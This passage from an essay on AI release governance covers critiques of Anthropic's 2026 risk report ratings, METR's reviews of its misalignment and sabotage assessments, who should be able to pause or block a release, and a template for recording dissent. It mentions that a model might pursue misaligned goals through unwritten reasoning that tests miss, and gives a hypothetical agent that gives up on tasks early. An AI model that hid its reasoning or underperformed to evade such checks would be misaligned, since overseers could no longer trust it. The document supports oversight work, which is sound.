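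Mowshowitz also argues that the report's own claims ruled out an overall rating of "very low". The report rates the risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic strengthens this objection by adding that risk to the others without reducing it for the chance of catching the problem. The company could reply that "low" is a broad category and that the risk is near the bottom of it, but the report lacks the definitions needed to support that reply.

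His other reason for doubt is less formal. He expected stronger arguments from a company with so much information and such an interest in making its case, so reading the report made him modestly less confident that the risk was low. That inference is legitimate if better arguments would have made him more confident. He also doubts that Anthropic would have noticed serious misbehavior, since it did not notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium", though he agrees that catastrophic harm in the near term is unlikely.

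The report also changed another rating, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, explains that the company retroactively raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. That change followed from a specific fault that somebody could find and repair.

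METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The reviewers therefore judged the quality of the argument separately from the truth of its conclusion, as METR had done with the staff survey in the February report.

The reviewers' agreement deserves only moderate weight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review can show whether Anthropic's reasoning follows from its facts, but it does not independently check those facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication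 review.

Since October 2025, METR has published reviews of all or part of five Anthropic risk assessments. Each review faulted some of the reasoning but agreed that the risk in question was low or very low. (METR disputed a narrower conclusion in November 2026, when it thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.) In this small record, objections to an argument have never overturned its main conclusion, though METR was mostly right about the faults. The record doesn't establish that the conclusions were correct, because a world with a 3% risk of catastrophe would usually look the same by now as one with a 0.03% risk.

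### Who should be able to block, delay, narrow or accept

If a company waits until someone dissents to decide who can act on the dissent, it will probably leave that choice to whoever is running the release. Separating the possible responses to dissent helps, because they need different amounts of evidence and suit different people.

| Response | When it makes sense | Who should hold the power |
|---|---|---|
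| Pause for a day or two | A doubt is new and nobody has examined it | Any reviewer who has worked with the system |
| Delay for longer | A particular investigation has a good chance of finding the flaw | A safety lead whose pay and targets don't depend on the release date |
| Narrow the release | Harm would grow with use, and people could reverse it | The product manager, with the safety lead approving each expansion |
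| Accept and record | The risk is below the limit, or no useful investigation remains | A named executive who answers for the harm |
| Block | Someone has confirmed a serious flaw, or the risk to outsiders is too high | The board or an outside body |

A company can give many people the power to pause if it limits the disruption each pause causes. In Toyota's factories, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section. An AI company could similarly allow each tester a short pause without an explanation, and have someone help them work out their reason during it. To extend the pause, the tester would need a reason, or at least a good track record. OpenAI's promise to stop launches based on qualitative signals would be easier to assess if the company published who could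 invoke it.

The power to delay should belong to someone who won't be penalized for using it. At Thiokol, the engineers could recommend a delay, but their managers could withdraw the recommendation, and those managers were on the telephone with their customer, NASA. A safety lead whose bonus depended on the release would face similar pressure. The person with the power to delay must also hear the dissent in the dissenter's own words. NASA's top officials made their decision without knowing that the engineers had objected.

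According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally only in places with better controls and had no plans to release it publicly. Risk is not necessarily the reason for withholding it, since Mowshowitz suggests that the model may simply specialize in internal work. He objects that the review before internal use was much shorter than the full review, even though wide use inside the company may be the most dangerous stage. A narrow release can become a wide one through many small steps that nobody treats as a decision, so each expansion should require fresh approval.

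Accepting a risk requires more authority than delaying a release, because a mistaken delay usually costs the company money, while a mistaken acceptance may injure people outside it. Whoever wrote the safety case should not decide whether to accept the risk when someone doubts it. The dissenter should not have to sign the acceptance either, because a signature given under pressure would hide the disagreement that the record is meant to preserve.

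It is harder to say who should be able to block a release altogether. An executive can weigh the benefits of the release but shares the company's interest in going ahead. An outside body can represent the people who would bear the losses but may know less about the system and has little to gain from approving the release. Oversight powers also give outsiders little protection if nobody uses them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

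Better access can reduce the outsider's disadvantage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like that of an employee and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR had agreed to do the October misalignment review before this arrangement and did it without that access. For its November review of automated research, METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These powers let METR inform other people, but the company can still publish a critical review and release the model anyway.

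Rules fixed in advance are one protection against a company that wants to proceed, but the company can change them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He would rather they honored thresholds even when a crossing seems unimportant, because people in a hurry to release will find reasons not to count it. By contrast, after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risks, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

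Both have a point, since a threshold written a year earlier may measure the wrong thing. A company could keep some flexibility by applying new rules only to later releases. The current release would have to meet the old threshold unless an outsider approved an exception. In the example, this would stop a manager from raising the limit from 0.1% to 0.2% on the afternoon the tester objected.

### A record for each dissent

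Whatever the company decides, somebody should write down the dissent before anyone knows the result. The record can be short, like the entries below for a hypothetical coding agent.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim doubted | "The test tasks resemble real use closely enough to reveal dangerous actions." |
| Basis | The tester spent about 30 hours with the agent. In two sessions on March 3, it gave up on tasks sooner than expected. The tester saved both but can't say why they matter. |
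| What would settle it | Two engineers repeat the tasks 50 times with realistic customer files. If the agent gives up as often as the previous version did, the tester will withdraw the doubt. |
| Owner | The head of testing, who does not manage the release. |
| Review date | March 17, or before more than 5% of users have access, whichever comes first. |

If the dissenter can't identify a claim, the first entry can be "the argument as a whole". The basis should separate what the dissenter saw from what they heard, and should keep their original wording even if someone later finds a more precise version. If nobody can think of anything that would settle the doubt, the owner should write that down too, since it is a reason to investigate less and consider a narrower release instead.

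The record should also state whether the doubt, if correct, would change the decision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers a scale with three levels. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and a critical issue would probably change the main conclusion. The published review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic addressed during the review.

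One of the significant issues shows how a reviewer can accept a conclusion while being open about a doubt. METR thought that Claude Opus 4 might be able to reason toward misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything revealing, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR still considered it unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. The disagreement slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion, and it published both the disagreement and its reasons for agreeing anyway. A more capable model would weaken one of those reasons, so the issue would then need another look.

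On the review date, the owner should close the entry, set a new review date or pass it to someone who can act on it. If an entry has been extended three times without investigation, the company has probably accepted the risk without admitting it, and the executive responsible for the harm should then have to sign for that risk.
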